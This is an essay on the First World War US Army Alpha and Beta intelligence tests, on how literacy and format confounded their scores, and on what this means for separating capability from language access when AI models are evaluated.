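# The Army Alpha and Beta tests and the problem of separating capability from language access in AI evaluation

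## How the US Army came to use two intelligence tests

The Army Alpha and the Army Beta were intelligence tests that the United States Army gave to groups of recruits during the First World War. The Alpha was a booklet of eight short timed tests, most of which required reading English. The Beta was for men who could not read English. Its seven tests used pictures, mazes and symbols, and examiners explained them by pantomime. Psychologists had never tested people on this scale before, and they still disagree about what the scores meant.

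One question from the Alpha shows why a single test was not enough. A ship carries provisions to last a crew of 700 men for two months, and the recruit had to write down how long they would last 400 men. Reaching the answer, three and a half months, takes some reasoning about proportions. That reasoning is the *capability*, the ability the tester wants to measure. But the recruit also had to read the English quickly and write a figure in the right place on the page. These are *access demands*, things a test requires that are not part of the capability. The *format* of a task is how the tester presents it and takes the answer, including the wording, the layout, the language and whether the tester uses print, speech or pictures. Changing the format changes the access demands. A man who could solve the ship problem when asked aloud in Polish might hand in a blank page when the same question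 came in printed English.

People who evaluate AI systems face the same ambiguity. When a model fails a geometry problem presented as a photograph, it may be bad at geometry or it may have misread the diagram, and the score is the same either way. Scores are similarly ambiguous when a model does worse in Yoruba than in English, or when it solves a problem but writes the solution in a form the grading program does not recognize. Evaluators will overrate a model if they blame the format for every failure, but if they never do, they will miss abilities that the model shows when asked differently. The army's psychologists faced this problem when they gave paper-and-pencil tests to a very large number of subjects, and they recorded most of what they did.

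### Who wanted the tests

The push for intelligence tests in the US Army in 1917 came largely from psychologists. Robert Yerkes, a Harvard psychologist, was president of the American Psychological Association when the United States entered the war that April, and the association's council soon offered its services to the Surgeon General, the head of the army's medical department. *Report of the Psychology Committee of the National Research Council* (Yerkes, 1919) quotes the original offer to examine recruits for "intellectual deficiency, psychopathic tendencies, nervous instability, and inadequate self-control." Slate (2013), following the historian Daniel Kevles, describes mass recruitment as a great opportunity for a fairly new profession. The plan soon narrowed to intelligence alone. According to a history from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), the aim at that point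 was to find and remove the men whom psychologists of the day called "feebleminded."

The army had reason to listen, because it had to form large numbers of strangers into regiments and ship them to Europe fast. As Lollar, Hamilton and Woody (2026) point out in *From the US Military to American Prisons*, it also needed a way to put men into jobs that suited their abilities. Once testing had begun, officers wanted it to help them choose candidates for officer training and spread able men evenly between companies, as well as remove the unfit.

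Yerkes chaired the committee that wrote the tests. Its other members were Lewis Terman, Henry Goddard, Walter Bingham, Thomas Haines, Lyman Wells and Guy Whipple. Terman had produced the Stanford-Binet, an American revision of the French Binet-Simon scale, and Goddard worked at the training school in Vineland, New Jersey, where the committee met. The existing scales required an examiner to test one person at a time, and by May 1917 the committee had decided that this was impractical for recruits. Testing a whole room of people together was new. Carl Brigham, a psychologist who helped with the army work, recalled that before the war many of his colleagues would have scoffed at handing booklets to two or three hundred men at once.

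### From examination *a* to the Alpha and the Beta

The committee prepared its methods and ran first trials between June and August 1917. In August the army's medical department accepted the methods for an official trial. Yerkes described them as one procedure for examining large groups and a series of tests for individuals. The group procedure was a verbal test, *examination a*, and by his description there was no nonverbal group test. A man who could not read English would have had to wait for an individual examination. The National Research Council's *Examiner's guide for the psychological examination of recruits* (1917) dates from this stage.

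The official trial took place that autumn in four large training camps, with ten psychologists at each. Yerkes's dates for it differ slightly. In the 1919 report he gave November and December, while *Measuring the Mental Strength of an Army* (Yerkes, 1918) reports that nearly 100,000 men were examined between October 1 and December 1.

An argument over what doctors' scores meant broke out almost at once. At Camp Lee in Virginia, 66% of engineer officers earned the top grade on examination *a*, compared with 27% of medical officers. According to *Intellectual and Educational Status of the Medical Profession* (Cobb and Yerkes, 1921), people suggested that the doctors were older, that the army had selected them differently, or that the tests did not suit them. Cobb and Yerkes later examined about 2,500 doctors' records and attributed the gap mainly to age and selection. They found no sign that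 the nature of the tests mattered much.

The nature of the test did matter for men who could not read. The Beta was meant to give men with low scores on examination *a* "a more favorable chance to show what they can do," according to the program's 890-page official history, *Psychological examining in the United States army*, edited by Yerkes (1921). *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (Warne, Burton and colleagues, 2019) quotes this passage and defends the Beta against Gould, the biologist who had attacked it in *The Mismeasure of Man*. The wording is good evidence that the Beta came after examination *a*, since nobody could have scored low on that examination before the committee had written it and tried it out.

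The Secretary of War approved testing for the whole army on January 19, 1918. Yerkes and his colleagues revised their methods during January and February, and a school for examiners opened at Fort Oglethorpe, Georgia, on February 4. Examination *a* became the Alpha. For the Beta, the psychologists tried out nonverbal tests on soldiers with varying amounts of schooling and English, and dropped some because too many men scored zero. According to Yerkes, the "new methods" came into use on April 27, 1918, and Warne and colleagues count Beta takers from April 28, so the two tests reached the camps together.

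The psychologists had the Beta ready before they began testing the whole army, so the camps never used the Alpha alone. People often say that the army added the Beta after rolling out the Alpha and discovering that large numbers of recruits could not read it. A failure of that kind did happen, but it happened with examination *a*, during the trial period.

Gould made the opposite mistake and dated the Beta too early. In the passage that New Learning Online's *Yerkes' Army Intelligence Tests* reproduces, he credited the committee that met at Vineland between May and July 1917 with the complete scheme: Alpha for literate men, Beta for illiterate men and those who failed the Alpha, and individual examination for those who failed the Beta. The army used that scheme from the following spring, but Yerkes's list of what it accepted in August 1917 includes only one group procedure. Issues in Science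 and Technology's *Pioneers in Standardized Testing* (2002) is more careful and credits the committee with "a prototype" of the Alpha. Robinson (2025), in *The Origins and Consequences of Mental Testing in the U.S. Military*, writes that the psychologists at Vineland quickly constructed the Alpha itself, which is fair as shorthand but omits the period when the army had only one group test. That period matters here because about 140,000 men had been tested by the changeover in April 1918, and their results come from a scheme without a Beta.

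### What the Alpha asked

*A Study of American Intelligence* (Brigham, 1923) gives the fullest description of the Alpha and reproduces the test pages. Brigham used the army's scores to rank races and nationalities, but the reproductions are useful whatever one thinks of that argument.

Part 1, oral directions, was the only part the examiner read aloud item by item. For one item, the men saw three circles and the printed words "military," "gun" and "camp." They had ten seconds to write the last letter of the first word in the first circle, the middle letter of the second word in the second circle, and the first letter of the third word in the third circle. So even the part with the least reading required men to understand spoken English and know the alphabet. Brigham noted that a man who did not follow the instruction would do no better with an hour than with five seconds.

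Recruits had five minutes for the twenty arithmetic problems in Part 2, of which the ship's provisions problem was the fifteenth. For an early problem, they read the following and wrote down how many cigars were left: "Mike had 11 cigars. He bought 2 more and then smoked 7." Brigham thought Part 2 was among the best parts of the Alpha, but he also remarked that its first items amounted to a literacy test, because anyone who could read them could answer them. By his reading, success on those items depended almost entirely on meeting the access demand.

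Part 3, practical judgment, had sixteen questions with three answer choices each and a time limit of a minute and a half. One question was why glass insulators are used to fasten telegraph wires, and the choices were that the glass keeps the pole from burning, that it keeps the current from escaping, and that it is cheap and attractive. Of the eight parts, this one was the worst at telling officers from enlisted men but the best at telling enlisted men from residents of institutions for the "feeble-minded." Brigham guessed that it did not measure practical judgment at all, and that the silly answer in each set worked as a trap.

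The other five parts were these:

- Part 4 had pairs of words that meant the same or the opposite, and the recruit marked which.
- Part 5 had scrambled sentences to put in order and judge true or false. One of them, "horses feathers have all," gave the Alpha its nickname, the "horse-feathers" test, according to The Harvard Crimson.
- Part 6 had number series to continue.
- Part 7 had analogies between words.
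- Part 8 was general information. Mental Floss picks out a question about what Velvet Joe advertised. Velvet Joe was a character in tobacco advertising, and a clever man who had never seen the advertisements had no way to reason his way to him.

The committee kept the time limits short so that no more than about one man in twenty would finish a part. Critics complained that this penalized men who worked slowly and carefully. In response, the army ran an experiment in which men worked under the normal limits and then with double time. The two sets of total scores correlated at 0.967, where 1 would mean a perfect match, so the men kept almost the same order. This is a strong answer to the complaint about speed, but it does not help men who could not read the page, since they would have stayed at the bottom however long they had.

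Examiners added up the scores on the eight parts and converted the total into a letter grade from A down to D−. Scoring 65% on each part was enough for an A.

### How the camps sorted men between the tests

When a detachment arrived for testing, the examiners gave the Alpha to men who both spoke and read English and the Beta to everyone else. Warne and colleagues, citing the official history, report that examiners usually sorted the men by asking each one whether he could read and understand a newspaper and write a letter home, which he judged for himself. Some camps also required a certain number of years of schooling, which varied by camp. Camp Devens in Massachusetts developed its own written literacy test, which included the question "Is a guitar a disease?" The test began with questions that a man with very little schooling could manage and progressed to college level.

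A slow reader with a few years of schooling might therefore take the Alpha at one camp and the Beta at another. Warne and colleagues, who generally defend the tests, accept that this makes comparisons between camps, or between the Alpha and the Beta, "shaky at best." They argue that it had little effect on what most individual scores meant. That seems right for men whose literacy was well above or below the cutoff, but much less so for men near it.

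The two tests did not separate immigrants from native-born men. About a third of foreign-born draftees knew enough English to take the Alpha, and Warne and colleagues estimate that 60 to 65% of the men who took the Beta were not immigrants.

Because the first division was so rough, the scheme included two later chances to correct it. Straight after the Alpha, men with very low scores, about 8% of those who took it, were supposed to take the Beta, as were men who turned out to speak or write English only with difficulty. After the Beta, examiners tried to recall the low scorers and test them individually. They used the Stanford-Binet or a similar scale for men who knew English, and a "performance scale" of construction puzzles, explained by gesture, for the others.

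In practice, recruits often missed the next test in the sequence. At its busiest, a large camp's staff of four officers, six trained enlisted men and thirty or forty borrowed privates tested one to two thousand recruits a day. Brigham admitted that the rush made it impossible to recall everyone who should have had an individual examination, and that some men were graded on the Alpha when they should have been graded on the Beta, or the reverse. He thought the examiners had graded most men properly. Warne and colleagues found similar complaints in the official history, which reported that there were too few rooms and examiners, that some men with low Alpha scores never took the Beta, and that many who failed the Beta never had an individual examination.

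Neither Brigham nor Warne and colleagues say how many men should have gone on to the next stage of testing but did not. The surviving totals can't supply a figure either, because they count only the men who did go on. For a man left at the first stage, the record might show a zero on a test he could not read, with no explanation.

### The numbers, and what the army did with the scores

In his 1919 report, Yerkes gave a total of 1,726,000 men examined before January 1, 1919, including about 41,000 officers. That total includes about 140,000 men examined before the Alpha and Beta were introduced, which leaves a little under 1.6 million. More than 83,000 enlisted men, just under 5% of the total, also had an individual examination.

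Warne and colleagues report that 483,469 men took the Beta between April 28, 1918 and January 31, 1919, and put the share at about 30% of the draftees tested in 1918. A lower figure, 386,196 men out of 1,552,256, also circulates. It probably excludes men who took both tests, because the difference of 97,273 is about a fifth of the larger figure, and Warne and colleagues say that a fifth of Beta takers had also taken the Alpha. The lower figure would then be the number of men whose only group test was the Beta.

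Each camp's personnel officer received the grades soon after testing. Yerkes listed their uses: finding men for promotion or officer training, balancing the companies of a regiment so that none was much weaker than the rest, grouping men for instruction by how fast they learned, and identifying those who might not be fit to serve. Between April 27 and November 30, 1918, examiners recommended 7,749 men for discharge, 9,871 for labor battalions, and 9,432 for development battalions, where the army watched doubtful recruits and gave them some preliminary training. Each group made up between 0.5 and 0.7% of the men examined. Yerkes was counting recommendations, which a medical officer still had to approve, although Warne and colleagues present nearly identical percentages as men whom the army actually discharged or reassigned.

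Yerkes was proud of how the army received the tests. After the autumn trial, about three-quarters of the regimental and company commanders who knew the ratings wanted the testing to continue. According to Warne and colleagues, however, some officers used the scores to balance their units while others ignored them, and the tests made little or no difference to most men's time in the army. Nobody was discharged because of a test score alone, but a low score could hinder a promotion.

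## Literacy as a confound: what a low score can mean

In one form of the Alpha, the first arithmetic problem was "How many are 60 guns and 5 guns?" Nearly all grown men can add 60 and 5, so a recruit who left the line blank had more likely failed to read the question, but he got no credit either way. A *zero score*, meaning no correct answers on a test or one part of it, does not show why the man failed.

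Literacy was a *confound* in the Alpha, a second factor that affected scores along with the reasoning ability the test was meant to measure. Good readers and good reasoners both scored higher, so an examiner who saw only the total could not tell which ability accounted for it.

### What counts as irrelevant

Testing specialists call what a test is designed to measure its *construct*, which in an ability test is the capability. *Construct-irrelevant variance* is the part of the differences in scores that comes from access demands rather than the capability. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), calls it "excess reliable variance" and defines it slightly more broadly than here, including habits of answering such as a readiness to guess.

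An access demand adds no variance to scores if everyone meets it equally well. The Alpha's printed English would have done little harm in a room of college students, but it would have produced a great deal of irrelevant variance in a barracks where some men read easily and others hardly at all. The amount depends on who takes the test, so nobody can determine it from the booklet alone.

Messick distinguishes irrelevant difficulty, which lowers scores, from irrelevant easiness, which raises them. A test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading makes poor readers seem to know less than they do, while a reading test is easier for takers who already know the passage. The Alpha probably had some of both problems. Each form of its information test included an advertising slogan, and one item asked what product "There's a reason" advertised. Choosing "drink" took some reading, but it was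 easy for anyone who had seen the advertisement often enough.

The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, uses Messick's terms in the chapter *Validity*. One of the chapter's examples is a mathematics test that relies too heavily on reading skills that English learners may lack. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the committee charged with revising this edition.

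A low score can have other causes, which need different remedies. One is random error, such as a slip of the pencil. The *Assessment Glossary* from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines random error as a component of scores with no apparent relationship to other variables. Random errors tend to cancel out over repeated testing. The effect of illiteracy does not cancel out, which is why Messick's definition includes the word "reliable." A man who cannot read will do badly on every new form of the Alpha. Test theory calls the average he would get over endless equivalent forms his "true score," an unfortunate name because his true score on the Alpha could be close to zero however well he reasons. A confound that lowers the same men's scores each time even makes scores more consistent.

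Lack of effort is a separate cause of low scores. A man may understand the question and be able to answer it, but not bother. His page looks like the illiterate man's, and if he is bored every time, retesting will not help with him either. Giving both men a reason to try would distinguish them, because only the bored man's score would rise.

The last of these causes is a test that samples too little of the capability, which Messick and the *Standards* call construct underrepresentation. An intelligence test made up entirely of mazes would require no reading, but it would miss most of what people mean by intelligence. A man who reasoned well about everything except mazes would get an undeservedly low score. Removing an access demand can create this problem, because taking the words out of a test may also take out some of the capability it is meant to measure.

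### The zeros of 1,047 men

To put its tests on a single scale, the army gave the Alpha, then the Beta and, where possible, the Stanford-Binet to a special group that included 1,047 men born in English-speaking countries. Brigham published how these men scored on each part. The table shows how many scored zero on the parts for which he gave a count, with percentages calculated from his figures.

| Part | Zero scores | Share of 1,047 |
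|---|---|---|
| Alpha: oral directions | 73 | 7.0% |
| Alpha: arithmetic | 66 | 6.3% |
| Alpha: practical judgment | 163 | 15.6% |
| Alpha: number series | 244 | 23.3% |
| Alpha: analogies | 284 | 27.1% |
| Beta: maze | 19 | 1.8% |
| Beta: cube counting | 54 | 5.2% |
| Beta: picture completion | 12 | 1.1% |

At first sight, this is what a reading problem would look like. A zero on Alpha arithmetic did not mean that a man would score zero on every test. The same men took both tests, and only 19 scored zero on the maze, so at least 47 of the 66 who got no arithmetic problem right scored something on it.

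Brigham thought the arithmetic zeros were probably due to "the inclusion of illiterates" in the group, because he considered the first problems little more than a literacy test and because the other scores were distributed regularly. If weak arithmetic were the only cause, one would expect the number of people at each score to decrease smoothly towards the bottom of the scale. The cluster at zero suggests that something else was also lowering scores.

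I find this persuasive for arithmetic, but it is still an inference.

Brigham cites no separate reading test of these men, and Warne and colleagues describe the group as literate enough to take the Alpha. If that description is right, complete illiteracy explains fewer of the zeros than Brigham supposed, and poor or slow reading may explain some of the rest.

The other parts of the Alpha fit the reading explanation less well. The examiner gave the oral directions aloud, and the first was to put a 2 in the second circle and a cross in the third, which requires no reading. These men came from English-speaking countries, so nearly all of them must have understood spoken English. Yet 73 scored zero. Some may have misheard, frozen, or found five seconds too short to get started with a pencil. Brigham suggested that two or three easier items would have reduced the number of scores at the bottom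 of the distribution.

Number series is an even harder case. Brigham called it the only Alpha test that demanded high intelligence almost independently of language, since the page held little but rows of figures to continue. Yet it produced nearly four times as many scores of zero as the arithmetic test. The instructions caused trouble from the first trials, when the examiner explained in one involved sentence that each number was "gotten in a certain way" from those before it. The revised version had four worked samples instead of two, and the examiner read it slowly with long pauses. Brigham believed that the remaining zeros were no more than one should expect, because just understanding the task took considerable intelligence. He may have been right, but a man who could have continued the series after a better explanation would also have scored zero.

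An easier test produces fewer zeros even when everyone can read it, because a man must fail even the easiest item to score zero. The psychologists deliberately made the Beta maze easy to get everybody started, and Brigham judged it "entirely too easy." The fall from 66 zeros on arithmetic to 19 on the maze therefore reflects at least two changes, less reading and an easier task. Practice may be a third, since the men had already taken the Alpha. Beta's geometry part, however, had a higher rate of zeros than Alpha arithmetic, at about 9.7% by Warne and colleagues' figure.

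When he compared the two tests, Brigham wrote that "no alpha test has less than 7% zero scores," but his own count for the arithmetic test is 6.3%, and oral directions falls just short of 7% before rounding. The slip is small and doesn't change the contrast with the maze. The larger problem is that he used the claim to argue that, language aside, every Alpha test was harder than the maze. Illiteracy may have caused many of the zeros, so counting them cannot separate difficulty from language. Brigham himself had earlier treated the arithmetic zeros as a sign of illiteracy.

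### Two men with the same score

A simple model makes the ambiguity easier to see. Let *a* be the chance that a man understands an item, and *c* the chance that he solves it once he has understood it. If he can't solve what he has not understood, and never guesses, his chance of a right answer is

*p* = *a* × *c*.

An invented recruit who reads badly but reasons well (*a* = 0.2, *c* = 0.9) has a 0.18 chance of getting an item right. So does one who reads well but reasons badly (*a* = 0.9, *c* = 0.2). On a twenty-item test, both can expect between three and four correct answers. A longer test of the same kind would estimate the 0.18 more precisely, but it could not distinguish the two men.

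A second test can. Suppose it presents the same problems in a way that both men understand nine times out of ten:

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Reads badly, reasons well | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Reads well, reasons badly | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |

The first man's score has risen four and a half times, exactly as much as his access. That calculation assumes that *c* is the same on both tests, which means that the second test calls on the same capability at the same level of difficulty. In general, the ratio of a man's two scores is

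*p*₂ / *p*₁ = (*a*₂ / *a*₁) × (*c*₂ / *c*₁),

and it measures the change in access only if the last bracket equals 1.

The assumption fails if the second test is a set of easy mazes. If both men now solve nine in ten of the mazes they understand, both score 0.81. An examiner who took the rise as proof of a reading problem would be right about the first man and wrong about the second. Warne and colleagues report that men who failed the Alpha often did much better on the Beta. Poor reading may have held these men back on the Alpha, or the Beta may simply have been easier for them.

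The model also offers a possible explanation for a large number of zero scores. Suppose the poor reader has a one in five chance of understanding each question separately. His chance of failing each item is 0.82, so his chance of getting all twenty wrong is 0.82^20, or about 2%. If he instead has a one in five chance of understanding the instructions for the whole page, and cannot answer anything without them, his expected score is still 0.18 per item, but his chance of a zero is about 80%. Zeros at that rate suggest a barrier to the whole page, such as illiteracy or confusing instructions, but do not prove one. A man with perfect access would also score zero about 82% of the time if the test were so hard that he solved only one item in a hundred.

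This is why Brigham's point about the easy first problems matters. For an item like the one about 60 guns and 5 guns, *c* is close to 1 for almost any adult, so a wrong answer is mostly evidence about *a*.

In the Alpha's synonym test, men marked forty pairs of words as "same" or "opposite," and examiners subtracted wrong answers from right ones. A man who marked every pair "same" would get twenty right and twenty wrong, and so score zero, the same as a man who left every line blank. In the model, someone who guesses evenly when he doesn't know the answer is right with probability *ac* + (1 − *ac*)/2 and wrong with probability (1 − *ac*)/2. The difference is *ac*, so the army's scoring removed the benefit of guessing on average. Brigham counted 393 men who scored zero or one on this part, and attributed their scores to illiterates who could not attempt it, men who could read but did not understand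 the instructions, and chance.

His second cause reveals a weakness in the model, because understanding a new kind of task from a short explanation takes intelligence as well as English. This means *a* is not purely a matter of access. If the test is meant to measure general intelligence, some of *a* is part of what it should measure, and how much depends on what the tester wants to know.

### When language belongs to the capability

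According to the *Standards*, it is wrong to speak of a test's validity without specifying how its scores are interpreted and for what use. Messick likewise treats validity as a property of how people interpret the scores. The questions alone therefore cannot show whether English is an access demand or part of the capability.

In one of the Alpha's later arithmetic problems, a U-boat travels at 8 miles an hour under water and 20 on the surface, and the recruit must say how long it takes to cross a 100-mile channel if it goes two-fifths of the way submerged. The answer is 40/8 + 60/20, or eight hours. If a teacher wants to place the recruit in an arithmetic class taught in his own language, English is an access demand, and he should get the problem in that language. If the teacher wants to know whether the recruit can turn a described situation into a sum, understanding a description is part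 of the capability, but understanding it in English still is not. Giving him only "40/8 + 60/20" would leave that skill untested. In a similar example from Messick, skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but both were parts of a broader "mathematical power" in American mathematics teachers' standards.

NCME's glossary distinguishes an accommodation, which changes how a test is given without altering the construct, from a modification, which alters the construct. Reading the U-boat problem aloud is an accommodation if the score is meant to measure arithmetic, but a modification if it is meant to measure working from written problems. NCME's *Position Statement on Testing English Learners* (2020) calls for research on language supports that leave the construct essentially intact, and for English learners' results always to come with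 information about their proficiency in the language of the test. For the recruit with *a* = 0.2, that would mean recording how well he read alongside his 0.18.

Suppose the army is filling a post that requires reading orders in English. Messick accepts that both sources of variance are relevant if the only aim is to predict performance in a job that needs reading as well as knowledge. An officer who must fill the post tomorrow cares about *a* × *c*, so the two invented recruits are equally poor choices. If he can send men to an English class before they start, he cares much more about *c* and should pick the first recruit.

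Even for a sergeant's post, the test can require too much English. The *Standards* warn against employment tests with harder vocabulary than the job requires, and the Alpha's synonym test paired "abstruse" with "recondite" and "execrate" with "revile," words no sergeant needed to follow an order. Even if reading matters for a job, that doesn't justify using the score to rank nations by intelligence, as Brigham did. The score was reasonable evidence of who could read orders, but much weaker evidence of intelligence when he compared peoples with unequal access to English. Facing History & Ourselves' *Racism and Intelligence Test Scores* describes his book as confirming many people's prejudices and so helping to justify discrimination.

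A coding test for an AI model raises the same question. Suppose the test describes a program in English and checks whether the model's code works. For a company whose programmers will write their requests in English, understanding those requests is part of the job, and a model that misreads them deserves the lower score. A company whose staff write in Korean needs to know how well the model handles Korean requests, and the English score might overstate that. A safety evaluator who wants to know whether the model can write a certain kind of harmful program at all should treat the English as an access demand. If the model fails, the evaluator has to try other wordings and languages before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

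AI researchers have begun to use terms from psychological testing for such questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capability as a construct that nobody can measure directly, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) argues that validity is key when a benchmark is meant to test something as abstract as reasoning. Both describe checking whether a test's scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same capability (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of different capabilities (discriminant validity). If models' scores on the coding test correlated more with their scores on English comprehension than with their scores on other coding tests, an evaluator would have reason to doubt that the test mainly measured coding.

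However, if all the coding tests are in English, they may agree with one another partly because they all require reading English, and the check would not detect this. Translating the task descriptions would help only up to a point. Most programming languages use English keywords and much of their documentation is in English, so a model that knew no English would have trouble with the work itself.

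## How the Beta replaced words with pictures and demonstration

To remove English from the Beta, psychologists built its tasks from pictures, symbols and digits, which left a man nothing to read, and had examiners act out the instructions, which left him little to listen to. A test can have either feature without the other. The Alpha's number series page, for example, consisted mostly of numbers that a Greek or a Pole could read as easily as an American, but the examiner explained the task in English.

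| | Explained in words | Explained by demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the task | Alpha arithmetic | Synonym test with samples worked on a blackboard |
| No words in the task | Alpha number series | Beta X-O series |

A deaf man who read English well could learn how to take a synonym test by demonstration, though the army never gave one that way. He could watch someone underline "same" or "opposite" for a few pairs of words and then do the rest himself.

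The two changes help different people. Let *i* be the chance that a man learns from the instructions what he is supposed to do, *t* the chance that he can then take in a particular item, and *c*, as before, the chance that he solves an item he has understood. His chance of a right answer is

*p* = *i* × *t* × *c*.

Suppose a Polish recruit reasons well (*c* = 0.9) and reads digits perfectly (*t* = 1), but has only a one in five chance of following an explanation in English (*i* = 0.2). His chance on the number series is 0.18. Rewriting the items can't help him, because they contain no words. A demonstration that raises *i* to 0.9 would raise his chance to 0.81. An American who understands spoken English but can't read would follow the examiner's instructions for the Alpha's arithmetic test but get stuck on the printed problems, so he needs a higher *t*. Translating an AI benchmark's questions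 but leaving its instructions in English likewise changes only *t*.

### Wordless tests before the war

Neither idea was new in 1918. H. A. Knox had worked on nonverbal tests at Ellis Island, the immigration station in New York harbor, where many of the people he saw spoke no English. Rudolf Pintner and Donald Paterson, of Ohio State University, studied deaf children, for whom most of the Binet tests were unusable without changes. Their paper *The Form Board Ability of Young Deaf and Hearing Children* compared twenty deaf seven-year-olds who had just entered the Ohio State School for the Deaf with twenty hearing six-year-olds from the homes of laboring men. A form board has holes of different shapes and blocks to fit into them, so a child can more or less see what to do by looking at it.

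The two men published a scale of such tests in 1917. None required a spoken answer, and in their view an examiner could give all the instructions in natural gestures. The scale therefore already had both features the army wanted.

This work influenced the Beta indirectly. Brigham credits Knox, Pintner and Paterson when describing the army's performance scale, which examiners gave to one man at a time. *Some Performance Test Norms for Children* lists the contents of that scale's short version: designs, a manikin and a face in profile, mazes, cube imitation and a ship test. Only the mazes have an obvious counterpart in the Beta. Brigham says the army used or adapted standard tests for two other Beta parts, digit-symbol and number checking.

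The army adapted nonverbal testing for groups. An examiner with one form board can test one person at a time, who finds out whether a block fits by trying it. Testing a roomful of recruits required a set of materials for every man, and printed booklets were a practical way to provide them. But a recruit couldn't pick up a drawing and turn it round. He had to imagine the pieces moving and record his answer with a pencil, neither of which the form board required. So although the Beta removed words, its move from objects to paper probably added some new access demands.

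It was also unclear whether a test without language measured the same thing as a test with it. *Children Tested by the Point Scale and the Performance Scale* asks whether performance tests, language tests or a mixture would best measure intelligence, and whether a person's language could develop out of proportion to their ability to perform.

### How examiners gave the Beta

The examiner stood on a platform in front of a large blackboard, which he could turn to show small copies of the seven parts one at a time. He had a demonstrator with him who never spoke and whose job was to do in front of the men exactly what they would have to do in their booklets. Orderlies stood around the room.

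For each part, the examiner first mimed a sample problem, often pointing to its features and drawing the answer in the air. The demonstrator then worked it on the blackboard in crayon. After several samples, the examiner motioned to the men to begin, and the orderlies went round looking for anyone sitting idle. According to Brigham, the orderlies had a vocabulary of ten words and phrases, including "Same," "How many?", "Hurry up," "Do it" and "Fix it."

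The examiner still spoke during Beta sessions. Brigham writes that he used as few words as possible and acted out every sentence. Gould's book includes part of the official script for the picture test, which New Learning Online reprints. The examiner opens with "This is test 6 here. Look" and closes with "Stop! But don't turn over the page." He could convey "look" by pointing at the blackboard, but an order *not* to turn a page is much harder to mime.

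Some men got help in their own language. Warne and colleagues found that the official procedure let proctors give brief instructions and feedback in foreign languages, including Russian and Italian. This is hard to reconcile with Brigham's ten phrases, unless his list covers only what the orderlies could say in English. Either way, a Russian speaker with a Russian-speaking proctor took a slightly different test from one who had only the pantomime.

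Examiners could use gestures to show men what to do, but could not easily use them to explain why. Before the Alpha, the examiner told the men that nobody expected a perfect score, that the army would use their results in assigning them, and that their commanding officers would see the results. Men taking the Beta learned only how to do each part. Gould thought that this made them more anxious. Warne and colleagues accept that the omission is a fair criticism, but they found no evidence in the record that it caused anxiety, and they point out that mentioning the commanding officers might have made the men more anxious. The omission could also have reduced effort, since a recruit who does not know that a test counts has less reason to try.

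### The mistake in the maze

The first part was a set of mazes, and its demonstration was unusual in including a deliberate mistake. The blackboard showed two sample mazes. The examiner traced a path through the first, and the demonstrator followed very slowly with his crayon. The examiner then traced the second, but on his turn the demonstrator went into a blind alley and drew straight across the line at its end. The examiner shook his head vigorously, said "no-no," and made him go back to a point where he could resume correctly.

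This was a way of stating a prohibition without words. A man who has seen only correct solutions knows that the crayon goes from one end of the maze to the other, but he can't be sure that crossing a wall is against the rules, because the demonstrator may just not have happened to cross one. Seeing that error corrected once makes the rule clear. The correction also showed the men how to recover from a mistake, by going back to the last good point and continuing from there.

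The demonstrator made a show of hurrying through the second maze, pausing briefly only where the path was ambiguous. The audience could gather from this that speed mattered and that they could pause at a fork. In the Alpha, a sentence or two of instructions would have conveyed the same thing.

In Brigham's account, no other part includes a deliberate wrong answer of this kind. The number checking demonstration came closest because it included a pair of numbers that did not match. For the X-O series and the digit-symbol test, the men saw only correct work and had to infer what would be wrong.

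### What the men did in the seven parts

The table gives the amount of work in each part and the time limit.

| Part | Amount of work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5 mazes | 2 min |
| Cube analysis | 16 drawings | 2 min 30 s |
| X-O series | 12 rows | 1 min 45 s |
| Digit-symbol | 90 symbols | 2 min |
| Number checking | 50 pairs | 3 min |
| Picture completion | 20 drawings | 3 min |
| Geometrical construction | 10 squares | 2 min 30 s |

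The time limits add up to 16 minutes and 45 seconds, but a session lasted 50 to 60 minutes. Demonstrations must have taken up much of the rest.

In cube analysis, each drawing showed a pile of cubes, and the man wrote down how many there were, including those partly or completely hidden. The examiner had a model of three cubes on a shelf. He pointed from the picture to the model and back, asked "How much?", and counted aloud on his fingers while encouraging the men to count with him. The demonstrator then counted the cubes and wrote a 3 under the picture. They repeated this with three more piles, each with its own model. The models were probably important, because a man who saw only the drawing might have thought he should count only the visible cubes.

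The X-O series is the only part of the Beta for which Brigham names a counterpart in the Alpha. The psychologists designed it to reproduce the number series test in pictures. Each row had some squares filled with X's and O's and some empty squares at the end, and the man had to continue the pattern. The first sample on the blackboard was a line of O's. The examiner touched each one with his pointer and then drew imaginary O's in the four empty squares. In the second sample, X's stood in every other square, and he swung the pointer in a half circle from one X to the next to show that the pattern skipped a square.

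The last row in the booklet was much harder:

X X X X O O O X X O X X X X O O O X X O

Ten empty squares followed these twenty. To fill them in, the man had to look at the lengths of the runs rather than at single letters. The row began with four X's, three O's, two X's and one O. A run can't be shorter than one, so the first ten squares didn't show him what came next. The next ten repeated the same pattern, so the empty squares should hold it a third time: X X X X O O O X X O.

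The last item of the Alpha's number series was 3, 6, 8, 16, 18, 36. The rule alternates between doubling and adding two, so the next two numbers are 38 and 76. Like the X-O item, it requires the taker to find a rule and apply it past the end of the row, but it also requires arithmetic, while the X-O item requires only counting to four. When the psychologists replaced numbers with letters, they removed some of the mathematics along with the English explanation. A man who did better on the X-O series than on the number series may have been helped by the demonstration, or he may just have been poor at arithmetic.

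It is unclear how well the substitution worked. The army's own writers said the distribution of scores on the X-O test "defies interpretation." Brigham guessed that the first five or six rows were far too easy. He would have treated them as unscored practice and added six more rows as hard as the last six.

In the digit-symbol test, a key at the top of the page paired each digit with a symbol, and the men wrote the matching symbol under each digit in a long series. To show the men how, the examiner pointed to a 3 in the sample, to the empty space below it, to the 3 in the key and to the symbol for 3, and then traced that symbol in the space. He did this for five digits before the demonstrator took over. Warne and colleagues note that the test closely resembles the coding tests in modern intelligence scales.

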